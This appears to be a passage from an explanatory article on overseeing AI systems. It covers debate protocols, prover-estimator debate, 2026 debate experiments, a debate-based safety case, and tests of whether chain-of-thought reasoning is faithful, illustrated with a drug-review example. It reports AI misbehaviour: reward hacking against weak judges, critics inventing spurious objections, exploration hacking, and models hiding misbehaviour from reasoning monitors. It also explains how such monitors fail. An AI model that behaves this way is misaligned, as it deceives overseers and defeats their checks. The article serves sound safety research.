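If a judge gives a truthful AI a probability of 0.8 and a lying one 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms of those probabilities is 0.29. For a judge who always believes the AI, the difference is zero.

### Letting a second model choose what to check

One random check finds a single wrong entry among 99 about 1% of the time. If a second model correctly points to the wrong entry, one check is enough. AI debate uses a second model to guide where the human looks. The challenger described in the previous section drew sub-claims at random, whereas the opponent in most versions of debate chooses the one it rates as wrong.

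*Doubly-efficient debate* is the simplest version with a mathematical guarantee. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains it with the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. The first AI follows a written plan and records every step. Where the plan calls for human judgment, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw, the AI predicts what a person would say. The second AI then points to one step it claims is wrong. A person judges only that step, and the first AI wins if the step is right.

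The number of human judgments stays the same however long the record is. The honest side also needs only slightly more computation than the task itself, even if its opponent uses far more. In an extension for cases where human judgments vary, the first AI predicts the probability of each answer instead of the answer itself.

The guarantee depends on trusting the second AI instead of a random draw. If that AI points to paper 37 and the reviewer finds the entry correct, she has checked one entry out of 99. Her check supports the other 98 only if the second AI would have pointed to an incorrect entry if there were one. To do that, it must be able to find errors and have a reason to report them. The game gives it a reason by rewarding it for winning. But if both models miss the same errors, finding one entry correct gives her almost no evidence about the rest.

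A step-by-step record that people can judge may also be too long to write. A model might recognise a bad trial quickly from patterns it learned in training, while a justification that a layperson could follow would take thousands of steps. *Recursive debate* is meant to avoid writing all of them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from code review. The second AI claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first AI traces through the function, the second disputes one call to a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second AI replies that the version in use differs from the documentation. The judge then only has to find out which version is installed.

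Suppose a solution has 1,000 steps, and justifying each one to a person would take another 1,000. Justifying every step would take a million, but if a second AI disputes one step and the debate expands only that step, the total is about 2,000. This reduction depends on whether the second AI can identify which step to dispute.

### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges. The questions were physics problems, such as ones about an iceberg or a train on a circular track. They wanted careful judges who couldn't solve the problems themselves, so they selected people who correctly answered all five questions on a critical reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong.

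The researchers fixed several problems by changing the debate rules, but one remained. A dishonest debater could often present an argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where. The researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. As far as they could tell, such arguments existed for every physics question they were studying.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors, because there are none below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false but can't say which, because anyone who could reliably tell could keep narrowing the range until they had factored the number. After many splits, nearly all the pieces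 of the range contain no factor, so a judge who examines one piece will almost certainly find the claim about it correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it has factors. The dishonest physics arguments were harder to expose because they looked like honest ones. Honest arguments were also long, and often needed every step to hold. Two that they wrote out less than halfway had around 30 parts each. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on one part, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

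A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument was of this kind. The reply was that an expert's suspicion may come from experience solving many problems, which is hard to turn into steps a judge can check. Nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the result shows that the problem arose in practice but not how common it is.

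Barnes and Christiano conclude that one can trust an argument only if a random search would find any flaw in it. The argument must either be small enough for the search to find a single wrong step or robust enough that it fails only if many steps are wrong. A 66-to-33 vote is robust in this sense. A 1,000-step proof that fails because of one wrong step is neither small enough nor robust. If the debaters can check nearly every step, they might as well write out the whole argument and run a model checker over it.

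This result is much weaker than researchers had hoped. The original theory suggested that debate could verify arguments far too large for anyone to write down, but it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always find the flaw. Iterated amplification has the same problem, because its tree can contain questions the model can't answer. Barnes and Christiano also believe that many important decisions don't have arguments small or robust enough to pass.

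### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Prover-estimator debate*, first published in 2025, removes the requirement that the honest side find the flaw. One AI, the prover, divides a claim into sub-claims, and another, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The prover divides that sub-claim in turn, and the process repeats until a person can judge a sub-claim directly.

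The prover earns a reward in each round if it correctly predicts the estimator's inconsistency. Suppose the estimator gave a claim a probability of 90%, but its probabilities for the sub-claims imply 97%. A prover that said "too low" earns an average of 0.07 times that round's stake, and one that said "too high" loses the same amount on average. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces the implied probability. The stakes grow every round, so an honest prover can recover earlier losses when the estimator finally has to agree with the person.

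To see how this deals with obfuscation, suppose that a dishonest prover's conclusion requires ten sub-claims to be true, exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator rejects the conclusion and gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. It would usually lose if it had to pick one to dispute. If the prover picks a sub-claim at random and says the estimator's probability is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, for an average of zero. To do better, the prover would have to know something about where the flaw is.

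Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees:

- **Completeness:** an honest prover with a suitable argument earns at least a fixed average amount against any estimator, however powerful.
- **Soundness:** for every prover, there is an estimator that keeps its average payoff close to what its correct answers would earn, with only a limited amount of extra computation.

The extra computation can be large. If each claim has *q* sub-claims, the proof's bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is about 33,000 for five sub-claims and a billion for ten. So the drug review would have to reach its total of 99 entries through several smaller steps. The estimator can also use the prover's abilities, so the theorem doesn't cover a weak checker facing a much stronger system.

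A suitable argument is one that satisfies a *stability* condition. Let ε be the largest chance of error that the estimator assigns to any of the correct sub-answers. The chance that these errors change the conclusion must then be at most

ρ · ε

where ρ is the stability limit. This ρ is the fractional block sensitivity from the previous section.

Suppose the conclusion is true but a dishonest estimator rates it false. If ρ is 4, the estimator's probability for at least one sub-claim must be wrong by 25 percentage points or more, and the honest prover can point to that sub-claim. If the conclusion depends on all of 1,000 steps, the estimator can reject it by lowering its probability for each step by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the prover gains almost nothing by challenging any one step. With *d* levels, ordinary recursive debate in which the opponent picks sub-claims at random takes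 about q^d debates to find a flaw. Prover-estimator debate takes about ρ^d debates to produce a useful training signal, which is far fewer when ρ is much smaller than *q*.

The first version of the paper had an error in the main theorem because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one sub-claim is true given the answers to others. The July 2026 revision instead limits how much each sub-claim's overall probability can change. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, the last three authors listed on the revised paper, found and corrected the error.

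Only completeness requires stability. If a dishonest prover presents an unstable argument, the estimator can still keep the prover's payoff low, so lying gains the prover little. But an honest prover whose only argument is unstable also does badly, so an auditor would miss a true answer but would not accept a false one.

One published response praised the mathematics but doubted that the protocol did much to solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. The original problem was to tell honest arguments in which every step counts from dishonest ones that look the same, and the protocol rejects both. The protocol's defenders replied that most people who knew of the problem hadn't realised that it threatened only completeness. The protocol is an advance for someone who mainly fears accepting a false answer, but it doesn't help a reviewer whose question has no stable argument. In the revised paper,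 Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the protocol mitigates the problem but can fail on questions that both AIs can answer. They suggest using formal proofs for mathematical sub-claims and debate for less precise ones.

There is still little evidence about how the protocol works in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran it with language models trained by reinforcement learning on long-context reasoning tasks. They report misaligned incentives even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

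### What the 2026 experiments found

Most experiments use a simpler form of debate, in which one model answers, another criticises the answer and a weaker model judges. The judge can read the whole answer, so the critic directs the judge's attention without limiting what it sees.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic makes a judge's verdicts on a model's answers more accurate. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the model argued for its answer without a critic. Their score gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by accepting every answer.

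| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant, although the Qwen gain was only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these pairings, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed the share of right answers the judge rejected. For the deterrence condition, this means a higher detection rate with few added false alarms.

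Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the last two pairings, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge checked the answer much less often when there was a critic, treating the objection as an opinion to report. A developer can test for both conditions before relying on a critic. But in a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same researchers attribute the gains to the judge being above a certain level of capability, and five pairings are too few to tell which explanation is right.

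These verdicts came from models that were not being trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. A weaker, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge and supplied the reward. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the trained model also learned to write critiques and earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution.

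In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the share of right answers fell, because the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy with debate peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training on the known right answers. Debate closed 45% of that gap, but this was only about two percentage points. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because developers without known answers can't tell when to stop training. Slower training may explain some of the delay in reward hacking, since the debate version used a quarter of the learning rate and devoted only half of each batch to writing solutions.

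The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also prevents the critic from explaining a complicated flaw properly. They describe a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training raised accuracy but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Rewarding a critic for finding errors can therefore also reward it for inventing them, so the person or model judging the selected step has to be able to tell real errors from invented ones.

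Extra rounds of argument seem to matter mainly under this kind of pressure. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made no measurable difference to their judges. Kenton and colleagues found that a weaker judge was easier to exploit, but that a rebuttal round could make up for this. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* used a substitute for training that takes less compute, in which a model writes several answers and keeps the one the judge rates highest. More rounds also made that judge harder to exploit. Optimizing the critic as well as the answers gave no improvement beyond the margin of error, so a fixed critic may provide most of the benefit.

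Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 decisions from human judges in five experiments. Judges chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one side instead, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Groups of judges who combined their answers by weighted vote improved from 45.8% to 65.3%.

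Debate helped these judges, but someone who is right 58% of the time on a two-way choice is still a poor final check. The paper also says the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. A developer therefore can't assume that a model judge will benefit just because people do. The results don't show that people are better judges of debates, since these models started far above the human participants and had less room to improve.

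### When single errors are bearable

The guarantees for prover-estimator debate hold on average over many questions. Training can make an AI right on almost all of them without guaranteeing that any particular answer is right. Whether this is enough depends on how much harm one wrong answer can do.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show to rely on such a guarantee. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

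1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A system that plays the game that well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays below a known limit, ε, while the system is in use.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome with that many errors.

The fourth claim is needed because nobody knows which answers are wrong, so Buhl and colleagues assume that the system makes its errors where they do the most harm. If ε is 0.1% and the system takes 100,000 actions, it can take 100 harmful ones at moments it chooses. This is tolerable if an unacceptable outcome requires thousands of coordinated bad actions, but not if one is enough. In their sketch, the system runs in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours at a time and is then reset, which limits such coordination.

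The third claim relies on continued training. Debates evaluate every answer and action while the system is in use, and the developer regularly retrains it on the results. Let *h* be the most harm one decision can do, *k* the number of decisions between updates and *T* the total number of decisions. With a perfect training signal, the total shortfall compared with an aligned system is at most, up to a constant,

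h · k · √T

The average shortfall per decision is then *h*·*k*/√*T*. If *h* is 1 and *k* is 10, it falls from 0.1 after 10,000 decisions to 0.01 after a million. This is reassuring when *h* is small, but if a single decision could cause a disaster, the harm comes before the correction, and a low average shortfall afterwards doesn't undo it.

In the drug review, a wrong entry for one of 5,000 papers barely affects the conclusion, and the reviewer can correct the AI when she finds it. But a wrong judgment that a fatal side effect is unrelated to the drug could kill patients before anyone corrects it. A low average error rate across both kinds of judgment doesn't justify leaving the second kind unchecked.

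The sketch adds a stricter check for the most important output, a finished research paper. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper several times, and the developer uses the paper only if every debate supports it. Repeating the debate helps little if a flaw exploits a bias that the human judges share.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind. One of the largest gaps is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. A debater might never use a particular counterargument, to keep it hidden from people. The developer would then see a stable, low error rate that depended on the model holding back. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect this, but none is yet a reliable test. One is to train the opponent further while keeping the suspected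 model fixed, and see whether that model's reward drops. If even a single error is unacceptable, the developer can't rely on retraining after the fact and needs evidence in advance that the system won't behave differently in use.

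## Whether the written steps produced the answer

Developers often read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for advance evidence of how the system will behave. This works only if the written steps led to the answer. Many researchers assume they did. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that, of 1,000 papers from the previous year that used chain of thought, 244 treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

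### Valid steps and faithful steps

Nwadike and colleagues call reasoning *valid* when each step is correct by the rules of its field and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. They call it *faithful* when it reflects the information the model relied on. Reasoning can have either property without the other. If the drug AI marks a paper yes because the abstract sounds confident, and then writes a correct argument from the trial's figures, that argument is valid but unfaithful. If the AI instead subtracts 5 from 8, gets 4 and relies on the 4, its reasoning is faithful but invalid.

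A valid proof supports its theorem even if the mathematician first guessed the result. Similarly, a sound table supports the conclusion about the drug no matter how the AI reached it.

She needs the written steps to be faithful when she infers anything that isn't on the page. She might trust the AI with the next drug because its method looked sound. But if it judges trials by how confident their abstracts sound, its entries were right only because the sound trials happened to have confident abstracts. She might also see no mention of the sponsor's name and conclude that it played no part, but her sample can't include a judgment that the AI didn't write down.

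### Changing a step to see whether the answer changes

Researchers alter the written steps and check whether the answer changes, because they can't directly observe what the model relied on. In a deletion test, they remove one step and ask the model to answer again from the question and the remaining steps. In a truncation test, they cut the reasoning off after each step in turn to see how early the model settles on its final answer. In a corruption test, they put a mistake into a step and often have the model continue from there. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that removing text tests whether the model needs its reasoning, while inserting an error tests whether wrong reasoning constrains what follows.

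If altering the written steps changes the answer, the steps had some influence on it, though other things may have too. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. In the five-step example, changing the difference between the groups from 3 points to 4 leaves the entry at yes, as it should. If a trial had no random assignment and also lost half its patients, either fault is enough for a no, so deleting one of them from the steps doesn't change the answer. The model can also redo deleted work, because it still has the question, or correct a planted mistake. An unchanged answer is therefore evidence of unfaithfulness only if the alteration should have changed the answer and the model had no easy way to recover.

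*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) proposes a more demanding test, which compares how much the model's predictions depend on each step with how the steps depend on one another according to the text. If the entry stays "yes" when someone changes the difference between the groups to zero, but flips when they delete a closing remark, the answer depends on the text but not in the way the text describes.

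A step's influence on the answer also depends on its position. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that the last 15% to 30% of the text typically had almost no influence. One likely reason is that closing lines often restate a result the model has already reached. The Llama and DeepSeek models tested depended on their written steps, but a Gemma model did logic tasks with high accuracy without depending on its steps.

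### Planting a hint

A hint test adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. Researchers compare the model's answers with and without the remark. If the answer changes to A and the reasoning never mentions the professor, the reasoning omits something that affected the answer.

*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes tests of this kind that Turpin and colleagues ran in 2023, which compared similar cases that differed in a biasing feature. The feature changed the answers, but none of the written reasoning mentioned it. This rules out the simplest picture, in which the question shapes the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned relying on a hint less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*.

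The written steps may have affected the answer even if they omit the hint. The professor's remark might lead the model to look for arguments for A, and those arguments might then settle the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), cited by Nwadike and colleagues, object that many of these tests require the text to mention every influence. By that standard, incomplete reasoning fails even if every step in it helped to produce the answer.

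A mention proves little by itself, since a model can mention the professor and then ignore him. Cases in which the hint doesn't change the answer are also hard to interpret. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* reports that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading hint in 67% to 76% of cases, and that many often failed to mention the hint. The paper classifies this as hidden unfaithfulness. That seems too strict when the hint made no difference, although an auditor might still want to know that the model had seen it.

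### Sub-questions in separate contexts

If a model never sees the professor's remark, the remark can't influence what it writes. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment based on this idea, using a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. The experiment compared three ways of reasoning on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In ordinary chain of thought, the model reasoned freely before answering. In the second method, it wrote sub-questions and answered them in one continuous text. In the third, a form of factored cognition, it answered each sub-question in a separate context that contained neither the original question nor the other sub-questions, and then combined the results.

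To decide whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, for instance, the model asked when each band formed and got 1996 and 2004.

| Measure | Ordinary chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a corrupted step | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Truncation score (higher means the model needed more of the text) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
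| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Answering the sub-questions in separate contexts did best on all three faithfulness measures but lowered accuracy by about four points. It didn't completely remove the influence of the user's suggestion, probably because the suggestion appeared again when the model combined the sub-answers.

Sub-questions in one context did better than ordinary reasoning on the corruption test but worse when the user suggested a wrong answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues still rank that method as more faithful overall, because they average the measures after putting them on a common scale. A reviewer mainly worried about an AI telling users what they want to hear should give more weight to the last row. On that measure, both methods that kept the reasoning in one context did worse than a model that saw worked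 examples but answered without reasoning, which lost 16.6 points.

Some of the gain on the corruption test may come from the form of the sub-questions. If someone changes 1996 to 2006, the answer about the bands has to change, whereas freer reasoning may give several reasons for the same answer. The sub-answers also sometimes supported more than one option, and the model chose between them without stating a reason, even though sub-questions are supposed to expose such judgments.

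The experiment used one model, now very old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But the causal argument for separate contexts doesn't depend on the model's age. If a drug AI assesses a trial's method from a copy of the paper without the sponsor's name, the name can't affect that assessment unless something else in the text reveals it.

### When no single sentence matters

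Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, ran deletion tests on 16 newer models and up to six tasks, including judging film reviews, grade-school mathematics and medical exam questions. For each task, they measured *necessity*, the share of steps whose removal changed the answer, and *sufficiency*, the share of steps that were enough to recover the answer without the others. They also compared accuracy with and without written reasoning, and sorted the results into three categories:

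- **Genuine:** writing out the reasoning raises accuracy by more than 20 points, and necessity is above 20%.
- **Scaffolding:** accuracy rises by more than 20 points, but necessity is 20% or less.
- **Decorative:** accuracy rises by 20 points or less, and necessity is also 20% or less.

Of 22 combinations of model and task, seven were labeled genuine, six scaffolding and nine decorative. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 55 points higher on mathematics when it wrote out its reasoning, but deleting a step changed the answer only 4% of the time, so its reasoning there counts as scaffolding. Its reasoning on film reviews didn't raise accuracy and counts as decorative. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 93% of 486 medical questions correctly, and removing a step changed its answer less than 2% of the time.

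Some of the high necessity figures are hard to believe. On film reviews, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88% and a sufficiency of 1.6%. This means that when given the review and one of its own steps, the model almost never repeated its answer, although the only choices were positive and negative and random guessing would have matched about half the time. Kimi-K2.5 got only 3% of the reviews right without written reasoning, while guessing would get about half right. It's more likely that the program reading the answers often found no usable one than that Kimi can't do the task without reasoning, as Basu and Chakraborty concluded after trying three prompt formats. Missing answers would raise necessity, lower sufficiency and exaggerate the benefit of reasoning. A similar problem came up during development, when correcting the program that read the answers lowered one necessity figure from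 73% to 3.5%.

The low necessity figures are more trustworthy, because they depend on the model giving a readable, matching answer. But they don't establish that the reasoning had no effect on the answer. The tests left the question in the prompt, so a capable model could solve an easy problem again. The reasoning could also contain more than one sufficient reason for the answer. If a review calls a film both dull and badly acted, removing one criticism still leaves enough reason for a negative verdict.

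Two independent routes to an answer are enough to bring necessity down to zero, because deleting any step from one leaves the other intact. Redundancy could therefore explain even the lowest figures, though Basu and Chakraborty argue that it can't. They reason that with *k* independent routes, necessity is at most 1/k, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% on film reviews would require 1,000 routes.

The paper's own follow-up experiment fits the redundancy explanation. The researchers wrote some reviews with a single cue and others with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. When reasons conflict, removing one can change the answer. For three models whose reasoning they had classed as decorative, necessity rose from 3–18% with one cue to 28–35% with conflicting cues.

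Basu and Chakraborty attribute genuine reasoning to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Their evidence is partly circular, because xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode and they classified the model by its behaviour. They also cite Han and colleagues (2026), who found that rewarding only correct answers made reasoning 10 to 14 points less faithful.

Asking for justifications didn't help much. When asked to explain why each step was necessary, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote about 18 steps instead of 12, but necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. So if the drug reviewer asks the AI to justify every step, she may have more to read without learning much more about what decided the entry.

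### Whether the cited evidence supports a step

A reviewer can also ask whether the evidence justifies a step, regardless of what influenced the model. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, have the model attach to each claim the passages it relies on and a confidence *c*. A second model estimates the probability that the text supports the claim, first with the full text (p₁) and then with the cited passages blacked out (p₀). The step passes if

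D(p₁, p₀) ≥ D(c, p₀)

where

D(a, b) = a · ln(a/b) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

measures how much evidence it takes to move a probability from *b* to *a*. The cited passages must therefore supply at least as much evidence as the stated confidence requires.

Suppose the drug AI claims with 90% confidence that 60 patients received a placebo. The second model puts the probability at 95% with the cited passage and 5% without it, so the step passes. Now suppose the AI cites the same passage for the claim that high blood pressure raises the risk of stroke, with 99% confidence. The probability is 95% with or without the passage, so D(p₁, p₀) is zero and the step fails. The claim is true, but the passage is not evidence for it. If blacking out the passage brings the probability below both *c* and p₁, the step passes if and only if p₁ is at least as high as *c*. The blackout therefore matters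 mainly for claims that look likely without their citation.

In a task where a small model had to report a value that appeared about 2,000 tokens earlier, its answers were right 99.5% of the time when its reasoning passed the audit and 63.7% when it didn't. On a reading comprehension test, another small model was right 81% to 83% of the time when its reasoning passed and 59% to 62% when it didn't. Only about a quarter of that model's reasoning passed, so the audit flagged many correct answers. The audit could still help the drug reviewer decide which papers to read first. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove the written steps produced the answer, because a model could choose its answer first and then write a well-supported argument for it.

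Their other experiments show that a model can also fail to use a correct statement in its context. They gave a small model two named values, separated by long stretches of filler, and asked for the first. With 1,024 tokens of filler, it got none of 400 cases right. When the researchers restated the correct value every 128 tokens, it got 399 right. A model could similarly write a correct table and then draw a conclusion that doesn't match it, which is another reason for the drug reviewer to recount the yes entries.

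### Reasoning that a model has to write down

The hints in most tests are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything. A commenter on *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* argues that results from these tests are therefore weak evidence about harder reasoning. If reasoning takes many dependent steps, the model may have to write them down to complete it.

In August 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*. METR gave models mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten earlier attempts, along with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, so a model that got one right had almost certainly used the clue.

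The 131 clues ranged from plainly stated answers to puzzles that took several steps to solve. For each clue, METR estimated the probability a model assigned to the right solution without written reasoning. If the probability was 1% or less, METR classified the clue as requiring written reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such clues, the researchers found only three in which the reasoning plausibly left out both the main steps of solving the clue and any mention of using a clue.

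A model passed if it showed the steps, even if it misdescribed where they came from. It could say it had dreamt the numbers, for example, as long as it wrote out the calculation. Under a stricter standard, which required the model to mention the clue, the reasoning was not reliably faithful even on hard clues. The looser standard is often enough for an auditor who wants to know what the model computed, but not for one who wants to know why it considered those numbers.

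METR also had another model judge from the reasoning whether a run had used a clue. That model caught 99.3% of the runs that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. If only one run in 1,000 used a clue, about one flag in 39 would be right, so someone would still have to examine the flagged runs.

The result has two important limits. The models often ignored the clues, so METR wrote a prompt to make the models use them, and this prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often. The 21,272 runs also shared at most 131 clues, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs would. *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) reports that a separate 2025 study by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind likewise found reasoning to be more faithful when the model needed it to complete the task.

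The title of a later paper, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), cautions against assuming that monitoring will work whenever a model needs its written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's *monitorability*, how well observers can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning, is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Training can reduce monitorability further, because a model penalised whenever a monitor finds misbehaviour in its reasoning may learn to hide it instead of stopping it.

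The AI's written reasoning is probably a better guide to how it compared two groups of patients than to whether a famous journal's name influenced it, because the comparison may take several steps and a preference for certain journals takes none. The drug reviewer can test for that preference without relying on the AI's explanation. She takes 40 papers at random, makes a second copy of each with a different journal name, and has the AI judge both copies in separate contexts. If no entry changes, the usual 5% cutoff gives an upper bound of about 7% on the share of such papers whose entry would change with this change of name. The bound applies to the method the AI actually uses, whatever it writes in its explanation, but covers only the influence she thought to test.

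## The three approaches compared on the same faults

The drug reviewer still has time to read only ten papers, and she can use that time in three ways. For sampled auditing, she reads ten papers chosen at random. For process supervision, she uses a model trained to check reasoning steps. It compares the AI's reasoning about all 99 papers with the papers, and she reads the papers it flags. For decomposition, she has the AI answer five sub-questions about every paper and checks 50 of those answers, ten for each sub-question. She also reads the plan, which lists the sub-questions and states how to combine the answers.

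We calculate the odds assuming that she makes no mistakes and that checking a sub-answer takes a fifth as long as reading a paper. The model catches 70% of wrong entries and wrongly flags 4% of right ones, as the weaker checker does in the two-layer audit.

| Fault | Decomposition | Process supervision | Sampled auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two isolated misreadings | Finds at least one 19% of the time, with 50 short checks | Finds at least one 91% of the time, with about 5 papers to read | Finds at least one 19% of the time, with 10 papers |
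| One misreading repeated in 30 papers | Finds it 98% of the time and shows which sub-question is at fault | Finds it almost always, or never if the model makes the same mistake | Finds it 98% of the time |
| Relevant papers never included | Not found in the answers, though the plan may reveal a narrow search | Not found | Not found |
| A 50-to-49 majority with one wrong yes | 1 check shows the margin, but the wrong entry turns up only 10% of the time | Finds the wrong entry 70% of the time, with about 5 papers | Finds the wrong entry 10% of the time |
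| A wrong combining rule | 1 check, if the plan states the rule | 1 check, if someone questions the final step | Not found |
| Entries written after the conclusion was chosen | 10 reruns in separate contexts, with no reading | Not found if the steps are valid | Not found if the entries are right |

Decomposition and sampled auditing have the same odds of finding a misreading, because each sub-answer has a ten-in-99 chance of being checked, just as each whole paper does in sampled auditing. But decomposition helps her locate the cause. Suppose the AI mistook a fall since the start of the trial for a fall relative to placebo in 30 papers. About three of her ten checks on that sub-question will find an error, while her 40 checks on the other sub-questions will find none. She can then have the AI redo that sub-question for all 99 papers.

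The model does much better on isolated misreadings because it checks every paper. It misses both misreadings only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), but it also flags about four correct entries, so confirming its flags takes half of her time. For the repeated misreading, the result depends on whether the model also confuses the two kinds of fall. If it does, it passes all 30 papers, whereas checking ten random papers still misses the fault only about 2% of the time.

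Suppose the AI uses the wrong combining rule, giving a trial of 40 patients the same vote as one of 4,000, and the largest trials found no effect. All 99 entries can be right, so she won't find the fault by reading more papers and has to look at the rule itself. A step checker that tests only whether 66 is more than half of 99 will pass the final step, so someone also has to ask whether a majority of papers is a good reason to believe the drug works.

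The AI's entries can be correct even if it chose its conclusion first. The reviewer can have it judge ten papers again in separate contexts that don't mention the conclusion. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that using separate contexts reduces the influence of a suggested answer. If the conclusion changed 30 entries, ten random reruns would include at least one of them 98% of the time. Some entries also change by chance when a model repeats a task, so she should rerun the same papers with the conclusion included and compare the results.

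### Whole answers or parts, when people do the checking

Splitting a check into parts adds work in practice, but the table counts five short checks as taking the same time as reading one paper. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured the added work in *CQA-Eval*. Six physicians rated 300 answers to real patients' questions, a third written by doctors and the rest by two language models. They rated some answers as a whole and others sentence by sentence, seeing each sentence in context. Rating a whole answer took 239 seconds on average, while rating six of its sentences took 460, so three sentences took about as long as the whole answer.

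Physicians agreed more about correctness when they rated sentences than when they rated whole answers (about 0.9 compared with 0.74, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less about the relevance of sentences than of whole answers (only about 0.3 compared with 0.71), probably because a sentence can be hard to recognise as relevant without considering the rest of the answer. Ratings of three sentences correlated strongly with ratings of six, so a reviewer can get much of the benefit without spending more time.

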